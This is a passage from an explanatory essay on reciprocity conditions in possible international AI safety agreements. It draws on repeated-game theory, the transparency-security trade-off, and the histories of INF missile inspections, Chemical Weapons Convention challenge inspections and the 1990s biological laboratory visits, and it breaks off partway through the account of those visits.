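# Reciprocity requirements in international agreements on AI safety and research access

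## What a reciprocity condition is and why states demand one

In international relations, a reciprocity condition is a rule that one side gives access or makes a commitment only if the other side gives something in return. States have attached such conditions to weapons inspections, tariff cuts, scientific exchanges and the right to bid for public contracts. They now face the same choice with artificial intelligence. A government may hold data on how AI systems fail, and companies in its territory may build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. That government must decide whether to share its safety data, admit foreign auditors, or open laboratories and markets to a rival only if the rival does the same. The United States and China, whose governments held talks on AI between 2024 and 2026, face this question most directly.

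The case for a reciprocity condition is mostly about bargaining. A state that opens its laboratories unconditionally gives up access it could have traded for access to a rival's. But some safety measures benefit a state even if its rival does nothing in return. If a fault in one country's AI systems could cause harm in another, a government may gain by telling its rival about the fault even if it hears nothing back, and a condition would then delay a worthwhile step. This argument is familiar to trade negotiators. Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in International Relations*, recounts that Arthur Dunkel, head of the GATT, the postwar agreement on tariffs, saw no economic sense in a country responding to foreign trade barriers with its own. Keohane added that doing so could still be politically prudent, since a country that delays opening its market may induce others to open theirs sooner.

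### Forms of the condition

Under like-for-like reciprocity, each side gives the same kind of thing, such as one inspection in return for one inspection. Officials can count the visits and defend the bargain at home, but the same number of visits can burden the two sides unequally. Ten visits a year cover most of the relevant sites in a country with twelve, but only a small fraction in a country with three hundred. In an exchange of unlike concessions, each side gives something different, such as market access in return for audit access. Negotiators can then match what one state wants with what the other can spare, though they will argue about what each item is worth. Parallel action has no reciprocity condition, and each side takes safety measures for its own reasons, whatever the other does. Neither side can hold up the other's measures to win concessions, but neither gains a right to check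 them.

The timing of a reciprocity condition matters as much as its content. A state may refuse to begin until the other side has committed itself, or it may begin and keep a right to suspend if the other side stops performing. If both states wait, they never find out whether cooperation would have worked. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* explains why states are cautious: when concessions follow one another, the party that moves first risks exploitation and has to trust the other. A right to suspend avoids this problem, at least if the first steps are small, but it also lets either side stop because of an unrelated dispute. Lawyers call one version of this a countermeasure, a step that would normally breach an obligation, taken in response to the other side's breach and meant to be reversible. In practice, such suspensions are not always reversed, and they helped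 undo New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

Political scientists usually sort reciprocity in another way, using Keohane's distinction between specific and diffuse reciprocity (*International Organization*, 1986). In specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange items of equivalent value. The items need not be identical, so a swap of audits for market access can be as specific as a swap of inspections. In diffuse reciprocity, the equivalence is looser, a state may treat its partners as a group, and cooperation depends largely on norms of obligation. A diffuse arrangement for AI might be a club of governments that all publish their test methods without tracking who has published more.

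Keohane took the idea from the sociologist Peter Blau, who had contrasted economic exchange, where the parties fix the benefits precisely and need no trust, with social exchange, where the return is somewhat indefinite and rests on a general pattern of obligation. Rivals ask for specific terms because they lack the trust that social exchange needs. Keohane thought neither kind was a perfect formula for cooperation, and looked to institutions, especially in trade, that captured some of the benefits of both.

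### How reciprocity can enforce an agreement

No world government exists to make states keep their word. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers and states can back up their claims, notes that states therefore generally rely on reciprocity to enforce arms control. The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in the theory of cooperation, gives a rough measure of when they can safely do so.

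Suppose two states have an agreement, and in each round each state either keeps it or cheats. If both keep it, each gets a payoff R = 3. If both cheat, each gets P = 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets T = 5 and the other gets S = 0. In a single round, cheating gives a state a higher payoff whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both cheat and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

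Repetition changes the sum, provided that the states care about later rounds. Let d, the discount factor, be the present worth of one point received in the next round, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose also that each state threatens the harshest possible answer, which is never to cooperate again after one act of cheating. Keeping the agreement is then worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, or 3/(1 − d). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

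d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5.

This assumes that the victim notices cheating at once. If cheating goes unseen for k rounds, the cheater collects 5 in each round before retaliation starts, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 0.5. The table gives the smallest d that sustains the agreement. In the last column, P is 2 instead of 1, so states lose less if the agreement collapses.

| Rounds of cheating before retaliation (k) | Smallest d when P = 1 | Smallest d when P = 2 |
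|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Inspections matter in this game because they shorten k, and they do not have to catch every violation immediately. Two states with d = 0.9 can tolerate a delay of six rounds when P = 1 but only three when P = 2, so a state that does not much mind a return to open competition needs closer monitoring. A government has a low d if it expects to lose office soon or expects a short lead to become permanent, and even quick detection may then not be enough.

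The game also assumes that retaliation can still hurt the cheater. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on verifying limits on AI, Daley (2026) points out that if monitors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. Nothing the victim does afterwards can take the model back. A known end date can also undermine cooperation. Keohane's notes repeat an old result of game theory that if both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. A little uncertainty about the other player can make cooperation rational again.

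### Tit-for-tat and false accusations

Permanent retaliation is a poor guide to policy, since one mistake would end cooperation forever. A milder rule is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other side's previous move. It became famous through two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, which Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010) describe in *Reciprocity in International Studies*. In 1980 Axelrod invited game theorists to submit strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won. He published the results and held a second tournament, and tit-for-tat won again, even though the 62 entrants knew what they had to beat. In general, the strategies that did well never cheated first, punished cheating, and forgave.

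Tit-for-tat can go wrong when a state sees cheating that did not happen. Suppose states A and B both play tit-for-tat, and B wrongly concludes that A cheated in round 10. In round 11, B retaliates while A, which has noticed nothing wrong, cooperates. In round 12, A retaliates in turn, while B cooperates because A cooperated in round 11. They keep alternating this way, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. Another mistake may restore cooperation or lock them into mutual cheating. If small errors keep occurring at random, the pair spends a quarter of its time, in the long run, in each of the four possible combinations of cooperation and cheating, for an average of 2.25 points a round.

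*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) discusses two remedies for this problem. One is to add generosity to a reciprocating strategy, so that some offences go unanswered. The other is to add contrition, so that a player who cheated by accident accepts the punishment. Contrition is little use against a false accusation, because the accused state has done nothing wrong. Generosity would work, but other players can exploit it. Crescenzi and colleagues report that a strategy which retaliates only after two successive offences would have won Axelrod's first tournament, but came 24th in the second, where other entrants could take advantage of it. A treaty clause that requires consultations or a clarifying visit before either side may suspend is a modest form of generosity. It is probably better than blanket forgiveness, because the states can use the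 delay to find out what happened.

It is unclear how well this describes real governments. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, the political scientist Dina Zinnes argued in 1980 that the evidence for states actually following reciprocal strategies was mixed, despite the success of those strategies in experiments. Joanne Gowa, reviewing Axelrod's book in the same issue of International Organization as Keohane's article, objected that the game leaves out what happens inside states and so exaggerates the value of Axelrod's advice to them. The numbers above are best read as showing only the direction of the effects.

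### The transparency-security trade-off

In the repeated game, inspection has no downside. If that were true of real inspections, two rivals could always agree to inspect each other, and the demand for reciprocity would be easy to meet. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom agree to limit arms, because a state can relieve its rival's fear by allowing inspections. They attribute the rarity to a transparency-security trade-off, in which access good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit.

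Their model has two states bargaining over a disputed stake. State B may arm in secret, and state A may monitor B. In each round A makes an offer or takes some costly action, which could be an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest in arms. An investment costs c and succeeds with probability λ, and everyone sees a success. An investment that has not yet succeeded comes to A's notice with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. Under a deal B stays unarmed and A offers better terms, until A catches B cheating. B will not cheat in secret if

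d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − c,

where S is now the surplus both sides save by avoiding arms and conflict, and G is how much better B would do newly armed than caught and punished. The left side is the reward that B stands to lose, weighted by the chance that its cheating comes to light. The right side is the temptation. The lowest τ that satisfies the inequality is what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

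Openness also has a ceiling. Monitoring may show A where B's forces are weak, and above some level of τ, A does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. The security requirement is that τ not exceed that level. A deal that depends on B's cooperation is possible only if the ceiling is at or above the floor. Where satellites and spies already give A enough information, the problem disappears because B need not open at all. And if monitoring revealed nothing useful for war, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because B could open further.

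The basic model includes monitoring of only one side, but in an appendix Coe and Vaynman extend it to two states that can both arm, and the main results hold. With two such states, like-for-like terms may look fair but can rule out a bargain that unequal terms would permit. Suppose state X must let its rival detect at least 30% of violations to be believed and can safely allow up to 50%, while state Y, with more hidden sites, must allow at least 60% and can safely allow up to 80%. Both would be satisfied if X allowed 40% and Y allowed 70%, but a rule requiring equal openness would leave no solution, because Y's minimum is higher than X's maximum.

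Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three arms contests. The most striking is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its forbidden weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. They needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which concealed the programmes. The office also guarded Saddam's life while the United States was backing attempts to overthrow the regime and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. American officials took the refusals as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

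Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so spies and newspapers could follow the work without inspections. A factory for civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required intrusive inspections. The British Admiralty feared that these would expose how low its stocks had sunk, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". The Cold War followed the same pattern. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but satellites later let each superpower count the other's missiles, and the SALT I agreement followed.

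These cases support the argument, but less strongly than the paper's best-known figure might suggest. The three contests account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman conclude only that the trade-off explains a substantial portion of failures. The Iraqi case also doesn't fully fit the model, which assumes that both sides know how dangerous openness is for the side under inspection. By Coe and Vaynman's own account, the United States was largely unaware of that danger. The outcome matches the prediction, but misreading played a large part in the war. The main model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman accept that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, since a state that complies may be punished anyway.

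### Rival explanations

Other scholars see a different obstacle. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, first asks whether adversaries are willing to negotiate at all. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to upset it. If that is right, no inspection scheme, however discreet, would have helped. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the historical record. Vaynman has since counted about 225 arms control agreements dating back to 1713, including the 1987 American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, signed by governments with very different aims.

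In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that political upheaval inside a state makes its rivals less sure of what it wants, and that this uncertainty can make an agreement possible. A state convinced that its adversary will cheat will not sign, but one that begins to doubt this may take the risk if there is heavy monitoring. Vaynman expects friendly states facing the same uncertainty to hedge by writing down what they used to leave informal and adding light reporting duties. This argument mostly supplements the trade-off, because it concerns when states find the exposure worth bearing.

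The type of technology also affects whether states can reach an agreement. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. A deal needs more monitoring when the uses are hard to tell apart, and each visit gives away more when the technology is widespread. Across 24 weapons technologies, they find that states failed to reach agreements on almost all of those that were both hard to distinguish and widespread. They call this combination the "dead zone", and it includes drones and cyber weapons. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish but confined to few places, and states have accepted intensive inspections of it.

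*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that AI in general looks like a candidate for the dead zone, but that limits on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could succeed even under a less than ideal trade-off. Daley places the large computing clusters that train frontier models somewhere in between. They are big, use a lot of power and are hard to hide, which makes them easier to monitor. But one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence work and military programmes at once, and a monitor checking a training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. Daley thinks better analysis does not solve this problem, because software that detects violations can also extract more secrets from innocent records. States would then share fewer records, which would leave more doubt and lead to demands for still more access.

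Governments may also care less about AI than they did about missiles. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicted that states would be less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear arms, because AI security ranked low among their priorities, but suggested that the gap might shrink as the risks became more pressing.

### Kinds of access at stake in AI

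Forms of access differ greatly in what they prove and what they reveal. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) mentions on-site inspections and access to code and data centres as methods an AI agreement may require. A fuller list of what states might trade follows.

- Test results come from evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and they may show a rival which dangerous abilities a model has.
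- Incident reports describe accidents, misuse and near misses; they cost little to send, but they can embarrass a company or point to an unrepaired weakness.
- Model access lets outsiders put their own questions to a system, so that they need not take the developer's results on trust.
- Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and since whoever holds them can run it, handing them over gives away the product itself.
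- Data centres house the computers that train and run models, and a visit or a usage log there can show how much computing a developer does and perhaps for whom.
- Staff can explain in an interview what no document records, and they know a great many things that no agreement covers.
- Chips, the specialised processors on which all of this runs, are goods that one side can sell or withhold, which makes them a natural payment in an exchange of unlike concessions.

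## Missile and chemical weapons inspections: the American retreat from "any time, any place"

An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a facility that an agreement covers. In a challenge inspection, one party demands such a visit at short notice because it suspects a violation. The United States sought the right to carry out challenge inspections almost anywhere on Soviet territory, with no refusals allowed, under a proposed worldwide ban on chemical weapons in 1984 and a proposed nuclear missile treaty in 1987. The terms were reciprocal, so Soviet inspectors would have gained the same right in the United States. American officials withdrew the demand from the missile talks in August 1987 and from the chemical weapons talks in 1991, after discovering that the transparency-security trade-off applied to their own side too.

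### The missile proposal of March 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The American draft of 4 March that year would have let each side keep 100 warheads on longer-range missiles outside Europe, so some bases and factories would have stayed in use. An inspector who found an SS-20, the mobile Soviet missile that most worried NATO, could not have assumed it was illegal.

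The verification terms followed on 12 March. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), the United States proposed exchanges of data, inspectors at the destruction of missiles, permanent monitoring of declared facilities, and short-notice inspections of undeclared "suspect sites". Officials told the Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, that each side would keep about 200 people at six to fourteen facilities. One official accepted that the Soviets could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters, but said the United States would then ask to see the KGB's. The official expected restraint on both sides because the Soviets had more to lose from such an exchange.

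Nothing on this scale had happened before. The nearest precedent, described in Joseph Harahan's official history of the American inspection agency, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), was a 1986 agreement among 35 states to observe one another's large military exercises. It allowed visits by teams of four, and the states made a total of five challenge inspections in 1987.

### The Soviet answer and the August retreat

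Few American officials thought the Kremlin would accept the whole package. But the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified records from both sides, reports that on 14 April Gorbachev surprised the Americans by offering Secretary of State George Shultz "any time and place" inspections, which went further than the Americans were ready for.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency noted that the Soviet draft treaty of 27 April included most of the American measures in some form, but not inspections of suspect sites. By June, Soviet negotiators were asking for access to American military bases in third countries worldwide and to any site in the missile deployment areas of NATO countries, whether or not the United States owned it. In public they called these demands more intrusive than the American plan, but in Geneva they could not explain key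 parts of them.

Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, thought much of this was propaganda. In an oral history, ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), he also recalls that each time the American team closed a loophole, somebody imagined a new way to cheat, and the team asked for still more access. A National Security Council official called the result the "Fruit Loops problem", because under the American proposal the Soviets could demand entry to a Kellogg's cereal factory and the United States would have to let them in.

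In July Gorbachev agreed to give up all the missiles in question worldwide. On 24 August, officials disclosed that the United States was drawing back from "any time, any place" inspections. They gave the Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification*, two reasons. The main one was that American intelligence agencies and European allies opposed Soviet inspections of sensitive sites. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy wanted no challenge inspections near intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology, and Britain and West Germany objected to visits close to their own bases. The second was that Gorbachev's concession would close the associated factories, making a hidden missile force harder to maintain. Defence plants were also a concern. The thought of Soviets walking around a missile plant run by the contractor Martin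 Marietta "drove our people up the wall," a Pentagon official told *Time*.

The new position was a steep retreat. According to *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a critique from the conservative Heritage Foundation, the United States now wanted short-notice inspections at only a handful of preselected sites and none at American and Soviet facilities in Europe. It had also dropped the permanent monitoring of factories.

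### Was the demand a bluff?

Some American officials probably asked for these inspections because they expected the Soviets to refuse. A participant in the talks wrote in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2012) that a substantial part of the Reagan administration did not want any achievable agreement, and pushed for "anywhere, anytime" inspections because they were unrealistic. *Time* reported the same about some hard-liners in 1987. But both accounts are second-hand, and neither names an official who admitted the motive.

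Carelessness may explain as much as bad faith. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group in Washington, told *Time* that "nobody thought seriously about what the impact on us would be" if the Soviets used their rights. That fits the March briefing, in which an official had considered a Soviet visit to the CIA but dismissed the possibility, guessing that good manners would prevent it.

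The administration argued that a total ban needed less inspection. This is partly right, because if no missile is legal, a single sighting proves a violation and there are no permitted stocks to count. But a ban does not reveal missiles at undeclared sites, which suspect-site inspections were meant to find. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency openly acknowledged that reciprocity was also a consideration. Because any rule "would be reciprocal", it wrote, the United States had weighed Soviet access to sensitive facilities and private property against the value of the inspections, and had decided to accept less inspection.

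Soviet sincerity is just as hard to judge. The Archive's editors treat Gorbachev's offers as sincere, whereas Glitman doubted that the Soviets would have carried some of them out. The American retreat left the offers untested. The reciprocity condition did at least force the United States to work out the drawbacks of its own demand, which it had apparently not done in March.

### The inspections both sides accepted

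The final treaty was stricter than the American position of August. Inspectors could visit only sites that each side had declared, 130 Soviet and 31 American, but these included bases in Europe. Harahan describes five kinds of inspection.

- In baseline inspections, teams of ten checked the declared numbers at each site at the start.
- Elimination inspections let them watch the destruction of the missiles.
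- Closeout inspections confirmed that missile work at a site had ended.
- Short-notice inspections tested whether any missiles had come back. Each side could make 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all.
- Portal monitoring kept up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one plant in each country, around the clock.

The short-notice inspections still had an element of surprise. Soviet negotiators had wanted plenty of warning but gave way, so the host learned which site the inspectors had chosen only a few hours before they arrived. Inspectors could look into any structure or container large enough to hold a banned missile, stage or launcher. They had no right to look into smaller ones, and this limit protected a good deal of unrelated equipment from inspection.

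Even this rule caused a fight over equal treatment. As Glitman tells it, the Soviets wanted to open containers that could hold the smallest stage of the American Pershing missile but refused to let the Americans do the equivalent for the SS-20. Glitman was certain that Congress would not accept the difference, and walked out. The chief Soviet delegate followed the Americans and conceded the point the same night.

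Permanent monitoring came back for a technical reason. In October 1987 the Soviets disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20 looked much like that of the SS-25, so inspectors could not easily tell the two apart by eye. The SS-25 was a longer-range missile that the Soviets could legally go on assembling at Votkinsk, west of the Urals. They therefore offered permanent monitoring at Votkinsk, and the United States allowed the same at Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made Pershing rocket motors.

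Neither team could enter the plant it was monitoring. At Votkinsk the Americans could scan every missile canister that left and open eight a year to measure the stage inside. Engineers built the scanner, a large X-ray machine, only after negotiators had written it into the treaty. According to Smithson's *Still Rudderless* (1999), it examined only two narrow slices of each canister. That was enough to rule out an SS-20 stage and presumably revealed little about the SS-25.

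Soviet inspectors also needed the consent of the five NATO countries that hosted the American missiles to enter their territory. The United States signed a separate agreement with the five, and each of them exchanged notes with the Soviet Union setting out the conditions of entry.

| | United States | Soviet Union and successor states |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | 31 | 130 |
| Missiles destroyed | 846 | 1,846 |
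| Inspections made, 1988–2001 | 540 | 311 |
| Own plant under permanent monitoring | Magna, Utah | Votkinsk |

The missile figures come from the National Security Archive. The best source for the inspections is a speech Ambassador Steven Steiner gave in Moscow when they ended, published by the State Department's International Information Programs (2001). A fact sheet from the same office lists 851 inspections by the United States and 540 by the other side. But 851 is the sum of Steiner's two numbers, so whoever wrote the sheet probably mistook the total for the American share.

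Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year, enough to cover about two-thirds of the American sites but less than a sixth of the Soviet ones. The United States could accept this imbalance, partly because its baseline inspections had already covered every declared Soviet site. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and both sides ended at zero.

There is good evidence that the two governments found these rules tolerable. Both used their full quota of 60 short-notice inspections in the first three years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, and by the end of May 1991 they had eliminated every missile they had declared. But the deputy director of the CIA conceded in a statement to the Senate intelligence committee that the treaty could not guarantee that no missile was hidden on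 Soviet territory. The United States had accepted that risk to keep Soviet inspectors out of its own undeclared sites.

Monitoring missile factories turned out not to require strict symmetry, although pairing the plants at Votkinsk and Magna had helped to close the INF deal in 1987. The Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* reported that when the INF inspections ended in May 2001, American monitoring continued at Votkinsk under START I, a treaty on longer-range weapons, with no START monitoring at Magna.

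### From the 1984 chemical draft to managed access

The chemical talks began with the same demand and took much longer. In April 1984 Vice President George Bush went to Geneva with a draft treaty to ban chemical weapons. Its central provision was challenge inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal. Smithson calls the idea revolutionary, since no arms control treaty then in force had even routine inspections between the superpowers. The Soviet Union rejected the draft at once. A Soviet text of that year, now in the Marxists Internet Archive, called it "the same old ploy" and accused the United States of trying to rule out progress. The accusation is weak evidence of American motives, since an opponent would have made it anyway. The draft still became the basis of the later negotiations, according to a chronology kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

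By August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was himself proposing very strict inspections of chemical weapons installations, and the United States had to consider what it would really accept. As late as 1990 American officials still had no settled position on how a challenge inspection should work, and talks on the subject had nearly stopped.

In 1991 Bush, now president, gave up the demand he had presented in Geneva. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* says that this concession, together with a promise never to use chemical weapons, sped up the negotiations. Heritage opposed the treaty and meant this as a criticism, but the timing supports its account, since negotiators finished the text in 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)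 in The Hague.

Managed access made the compromise possible. These rules let a host protect secrets during an inspection, for example by covering equipment or limiting where inspectors go. Britain had worked on the problem by holding six practice challenge inspections at home. One lesson was that the host should decide beforehand what it must hide at each site, such as part of an aircraft or a single room. It can then start with a cautious offer and allow more access until only those things remain hidden.

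### How a managed inspection runs

The rules are in Article IX of the Convention and Part X of its Verification Annex. An inspection would go roughly as follows.

1. A member state sends the OPCW a request that names the site and explains its suspicion. The site can be anywhere on the other state's territory, declared or not.
2. The OPCW's director-general tells the host at least 12 hours before the team lands. The Executive Council, a committee of member states, has 12 hours to stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only by a three-quarters vote in which neither the accuser nor the accused takes part.
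3. The host may dispute the boundary of the site and propose a wider one. It must bring the team to a boundary within 36 hours of landing, and the two then have up to 72 hours to agree. In the meantime they watch the exits, so that nobody can quietly drive the evidence away.
4. The host must let the team in no later than 108 hours after it landed. The two sides negotiate access place by place, and the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to the substances that the Convention lists, or ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random.
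5. Wherever the host gives less than full access, it has to make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in some other way.
6. The team has 84 hours on site unless the host agrees to more. Its report describes the access it received, and the Executive Council then considers whether the host broke the Convention and whether the accuser abused its right.

Suppose inspectors want to enter a hangar that contains a secret aircraft. The host might cover the aircraft, let them walk around it, and allow them to wipe the floor and drains for traces of nerve agent. They would learn whether anyone had handled chemical weapons there but almost nothing about the aircraft. This works because a forbidden chemical leaves traces unrelated to most military secrets. If the same object contained both the secret and the violation, covering it would hide both.

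Neither treaty kept all of "any time, any place". The INF Treaty limited surprise inspections to declared sites, while the chemical weapons treaty allows inspections anywhere but lets the host keep inspectors outside for up to four and a half days after they land.

### The American exemptions of 1998

The United States then narrowed the bargain again in the law that Congress passed in October 1998 to carry out the Convention. Smithson identifies three exemptions in that law. One lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that "may pose a threat" to national security interests, although the Convention gives no such right. Another bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. The third raised the concentration at which a plant must declare mixtures containing chemicals of concern from 30%, which negotiators had informally settled on, to 80%. This took many plants out of the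 system.

Smithson found that the chemical industry's main trade association had backed the treaty throughout and had not asked for the exemptions. Clinton administration officials called the right of refusal boilerplate that no president would use. Senator Pete Domenici answered that a clause nobody meant to use would only invite other countries to write their own.

Within a year, there were signs that other countries were following the American example. Two governments told the head of the OPCW that they would copy the ban on exporting samples. Russia and South Korea resisted the marking and sampling of their weapons in almost the same words as American officials, and India objected to weighing equipment after the United States had refused to let inspectors weigh its containers of chemical agent. Smithson concedes that India may have learned of the American refusal in some other way. The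 United States was also late in declaring its chemical plants, and several governments, including France, Germany, Italy and China, threatened to stop inspections in their own countries until it did. A state that weakens a rule in a two-party treaty can expect one rival to respond, but this treaty had more than a hundred members, and any of them could treat an exemption as a precedent.

Smithson is a severe critic and relied partly on anonymous interviews, so the details deserve some caution. But the text of the exemptions does not depend on those interviews. The right of refusal does more damage than the other two exemptions because a rival that wants to keep its own suspect sites closed can now cite American law.

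Smithson reported in mid-1999 that challenge inspection remained untried, and no state is publicly known to have requested one since. The OPCW (2025) still prepares for such a request, and reported on its readiness in July 2025 because its members had asked it to improve. Governments may have held back because the threat of inspection alone deters cheating. They may also fear that a team will find nothing, or that the accused state will respond with a request of its own. The official who predicted mutual restraint in March 1987 was perhaps right about how governments behave. But if governments are afraid to use their right to request inspections, that right gives little assurance about what happens at undeclared sites.

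## Visits to biological laboratories, 1992 to 2001

In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to open biological laboratories to one another's experts, so that Russia could show it had ended a banned weapons programme. No other case more closely resembles letting a rival into an AI laboratory, because the visitors had to judge research, and much of the equipment they saw also had lawful uses. Each side made four visits in 1993 and 1994. The exchange then broke down over which sites each had to open. It left American drug companies hostile to a wider inspection treaty, which the United States rejected in 2001.

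### The covert Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspection rules. Britain's original proposal included on-site verification and a ban on research. According to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, American and Soviet negotiators removed both from the final text.

The United States had by then given up its biological weapons through parallel action, with President Nixon renouncing them in November 1969 without asking for anything in return. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme. In *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, Leitenberg (1996) drew on interviews with American, British and Russian officials and concluded that Soviet intelligence had apparently never believed Nixon. Nixon's decision gave nobody a right to inspect American facilities, so Soviet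 intelligence had little reason to change its view. Leitenberg also cites Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, as saying that the Soviet military advised signing the treaty because, without international controls, nobody would know if the Soviet Union broke it.

Much of the biological weapons work took place under civilian cover. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, some of them part of a supposedly civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat. Biopreparat employed about 25,000 people and also made ordinary medicines. At Berdsk and Omutninsk it kept idle production lines, presumably to make germs for weapons at short notice.

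Western governments learned much of this from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who denied everything but in 1990 invited American and British experts to see for themselves. The fullest account of what followed is *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in every visit. Kelly recalls that Gorbachev's invitation was unreserved at first, but that by late 1990 Soviet officials expected return visits.

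The experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, after long negotiations that gave their hosts time to clean up. At Obolensk, officials kept them out of the plague laboratories, claiming a quarantine. At Koltsovo, technicians said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said the milling machines were for grinding salt.

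A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. Three were military sites from the programme that Nixon had ended, where the team found derelict filling lines and storage bunkers. The team claimed that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve, the same thing the West suspected the Soviet Union of doing.

### The terms of 1992

Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the violation in 1992, and the three governments then formalized the visits. The U.S. State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992) reproduces their joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Statement. Russia agreed to allow visits to "any non-military biological site at any time", with unrestricted access, sampling, staff interviews and recording, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. "Comparable visits" to American and British sites would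 follow. For military sites, the statement only set up a working group to discuss visits "on a reciprocal basis" and created no right of entry.

Russia thus had to host visits first, and its right to return visits was less firm than the text suggested. A senior American official told reporters that Russians would see civilian laboratories in the United States only if the first visits in Russia went well (Dybvik, 1992, *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program*).

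The statement also did not define what counted as equal. The parties planned visits in batches of four, but Kelly says it was never clear whether Britain and the United States counted as one party or two. The two systems also divided military from civilian sites differently. Russia had put weapons work into state-run institutes with civilian names. Much of the comparable American equipment belonged to private companies, which had made no promise to Russia and had competitors to worry about.

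| Date | Visitors | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo, Leningrad |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Dugway, Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff, Salk Institute (Swiftwater) |
| November 1992 | American and British | Pasechnik's former institute, St Petersburg |
| October 1993 | American and British | Pokrov, Berdsk |
| January 1994 | American and British | Omutninsk, Obolensk |
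| February 1994 | Russian | Pfizer at Vigo and Groton, Plum Island |
| March 1994 | Russian | Evans Medical, Liverpool |

These dates come from Kelly, and other sources differ slightly. A British minister's answer in Hansard (1994) puts the autumn visits in September 1993, and Leitenberg places the first Russian visits to American sites in mid-1992.

### What the visitors saw

In November 1992, American and British observers attended a Russian inquiry that Yeltsin had ordered. They ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry then found nothing wrong with the institute's current work, which deeply frustrated the observers.

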